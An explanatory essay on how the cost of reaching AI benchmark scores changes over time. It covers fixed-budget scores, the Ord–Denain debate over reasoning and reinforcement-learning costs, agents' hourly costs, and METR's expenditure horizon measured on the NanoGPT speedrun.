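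As the cost of frontier scores rises, a buyer with a fixed budget falls further and further behind. Suppose the cost of the record score rises 3-fold a year, the low end of the range, and that once a score is reached, its cost falls 5.3-fold a year. A buyer who can just afford today's record can afford next year's record eight months after it appears, and the following year's 16 months after it appears. If the cost of the record instead rises 18-fold a year, the wait for next year's record is about 21 months.

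Part of the progress in benchmark scores is associated with higher spending. For frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain drops from 1.30 logits to 0.68 when the study holds cost constant, so about half of the gain is associated with spending more. The drops are smaller on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.10 to 0.89.

The "half" also depends on which models are included. Among only the seven GPQA Diamond record holders, the gain is 1.00 logits a year whether or not the regression includes cost. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time, but the different result is a reason not to treat the "half" as a measured causal effect.

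The study suggests that AIME and SWE-bench Verified benefited from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. The philosopher Toby Ord reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about AIME. Ord split the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model between longer reasoning and better answers at the same length. Longer reasoning accounted for 45 of the 49 points gained on AIME and 15 of the 24 gained on GPQA Diamond. Ord warns that the AIME split is partly a result of fitting a straight line to scores that can't pass 100%.

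The two findings are probably compatible, because Ord counts tokens and *The Price of Progress* counts dollars. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a model can write ten times as much for the same money. Ord would attribute the resulting gain to longer reasoning, while *The Price of Progress* would count it as progress at constant cost.

### Score at a fixed budget

The natural complement to C(s, t) is the best score available for a given amount of money:

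S(x, t) = the maximum of S(m) over all models m available by date t with c(m, t) ≤ x

Each effort setting of a model counts separately. C(s, t), the cost of reaching score s, and S(x, t), the score reached with budget x, come from the same curve of score against cost. In the two imagined worlds, the falling prices show up at a small budget and the new abilities at a large one, so seeing both takes at least two budgets.

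In *The Price of Progress*, g is the yearly gain at a fixed budget. A buyer who starts at 50% and never spends more would reach 66% after a year on GPQA Diamond, 71% on SWE-bench Verified and 90% on AIME. These figures are averages from a fitted line, and the best observed GPQA Diamond scores under the lower price caps level off. On AIME, however, models that cost $0.10 to run on the whole test matched the earlier scores of $1.00 models in only about three months.

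METR points out that most published benchmark results are already scores at some fixed budget, though testers often set that budget in tokens or attempts rather than money. McFadyen and colleagues argue that as models advance, a low limit hides more of what they can do, because newer models make better use of a large budget.

A tighter budget limit can also make a nearly saturated test informative again. The UK AI Security Institute capped models at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because models without the cap succeeded too often for the institute to calculate their time horizons. The test still has a maximum score, but the tester can keep lowering the budget as models improve, which amounts to measuring cost.

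### Ord and Denain on lasting costs

If each new record costs more, it matters whether the extra cost lasts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that it does. Reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question, so the total grows with use.

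Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. In charts that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for training, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. By late 2025, Ord thought, it cost nearly as much as the rest of training, so later gains would have to come mainly from spending more on each answer.

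In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepted that a new and harder task often takes a lot of computation at first, but argued that the cost of any given ability then falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose the first model that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

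Denain also doubted the estimate for reinforcement learning. The estimate is based on the slopes of lines through a few points in charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and better training methods can change those slopes. In one study of such methods, the score rose more than twice as steeply with one as with another.

Ord doesn't deny that prices fall, and in the comments on *How well does RL scale* estimates that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Denain and Ord could both be right, because they are mostly talking about different things. Denain follows the price of one ability as it gets older, while Ord follows the price of the best ability on sale at each date. If companies use every gain in efficiency to let models reason for longer, the best model never gets cheaper, even though each older ability does.

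Ord and Denain differ about how fast costs fall, and Ord also considers a limit on what people will pay. Many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI, and Ord can imagine that rising to about $10. But Ord estimates that another improvement as large as GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation per answer. If buyers pay ten times as much, efficiency has to improve 100-fold to make up the rest. That takes four years at Ord's rate and two to three years at Denain's. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since Ord's refers to the cost per token and Denain's also includes the savings from using fewer tokens.

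Another commenter replied that people will pay more because models will do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems more plausible for companies than for consumers. A business that pays an engineer $1,000 for a day's work has reason to pay an agent a few hundred dollars for the same result, but someone with everyday questions may get little extra value from a longer answer.

The dispute depends partly on whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates agents' hourly costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a person would need. At its cheapest point, o3 cost about $40 an hour, but at its full time horizon of an hour and a half it cost $350, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord concluded, on moderate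 evidence, that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and compared the leading models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, an online analysis of METR's data on individual tasks, reaches the opposite conclusion. For tasks near a model's time horizon, successful attempts by recent leading models cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen from one model to the next. When the analysis counts only successes that stay under a spending cap of 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubles about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

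The analysis also identifies a flaw in Ord's method. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method gives a figure of over $10. It uses the budget per task at which the time horizon reaches that length, and the time horizon also depends on successes at much longer and more expensive tasks. The chart's costs for o3 and GPT-5 were also rough estimates based on o1's prices, and Ord had suspected they were too high.

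The task-level analysis is the better evidence, but it has weaknesses too. It estimates each cost from a total token count and an average of the input and output prices. Successful attempts may also be unusually cheap, although including the failures didn't produce a rising trend. And since the cap is a share of the human cost, the allowed spending grows with the length of the task. The longest task a model can do may therefore keep getting more expensive, as Ord says, without any rise in the price of an hour's worth of work.

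In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord predicted that progress would slow noticeably from 2027. He added that a benchmark that ignores cost might hardly show the slowdown, because its scores can keep rising as long as someone pays for them.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that combines ability with spending. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. Agents tend to progress quickly and then stall, while people progress more steadily, so the agent is the better use of money only below the horizon.

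METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

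Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for tokens and chips. METR reran their solutions many times because random variation in training time had made some look faster than they were. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 60% and 50% of those improvements, respectively, but the horizons don't include this discount.

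The result depends heavily on the estimate for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as long and moves it from behind GPT-5.5 to ahead of it. METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved, but that holds only across the two higher cost assumptions.

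The expenditure horizon is expressed in dollars, but it mostly measures how far an agent can get. If an agent stalls after a 1.3% improvement, which would cost about $3,300 in human work, its horizon is about $3,300 whether it spent $1,000 or $10. METR's agents spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, probably inefficiently, yet METR expects that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizons. In the imagined world of falling prices, the horizon would soon stop growing.

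METR also describes a measure that responds more to price, the saving from using the agent. This is the human cost of matching the agent's result minus what the agent spent, at the budget where the difference is largest. In the example, the human cost is $3,300, so the saving is $2,300 if the agent needs $1,000 and $3,290 if it needs $10. The saving can't exceed $3,300 until the agent can do more.

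The horizon has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget. According to METR, one measure that still works then is the human cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's cost of reaching it. If the human cost stays constant, this ratio changes only when the agent's cost does.

### When falling prices matter more than new records

The best argument for following cost is that wide use depends on price. Few people would notice a model that could do a useful job for $50,000, but many could use it at $500. A record score shows when a model could first do the job, but not when the price fell enough for many people to use it. It can also mislead if it came from spending much more on the same test. *The Price of Progress* warns that if the cost of the best performance keeps rising, access could narrow to a small group of wealthy users, which a chart of record scores wouldn't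 show.

Many buyers also need only a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. Once models nearly always succeed at short tasks, the first engineer will care mainly about price. For the second engineer, a cheaper model that stops after two hours is a poor substitute for one that can work all day.

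Some abilities matter as soon as they exist, whatever they cost. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A conjecture needs to be disproved only once, so the cost of producing the same disproof a year later matters little. Similarly, a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what a rich attacker can do now. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at both ends of the spending range to show what well-funded groups could achieve and what is within reach of everyone else.

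Record scores can also keep measuring progress after a single test saturates, if they draw on many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the 725-fold fall in the cost of 75% on GPQA Diamond, scores 156 on the index, against 147 for o3. Claude Fable 5, released a month before Luna, scores 162. The cost of matching o3's old score does not reflect Luna's improvement over o3 or Fable 5's lead over Luna.

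In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, who worked on Epoch AI's 2025 price analysis, describes how two trends make it harder to prepare for what AI will soon be able to do: testers have to spend more to see the best that models can achieve, but the same performance quickly becomes cheap. An expensive record therefore gives early warning, because someone who knows that an ability costs $50,000 today, and how fast such costs usually fall, can estimate when it will cost $500. The falling cost of an old score offers no comparable way to estimate when a model will first do something new.
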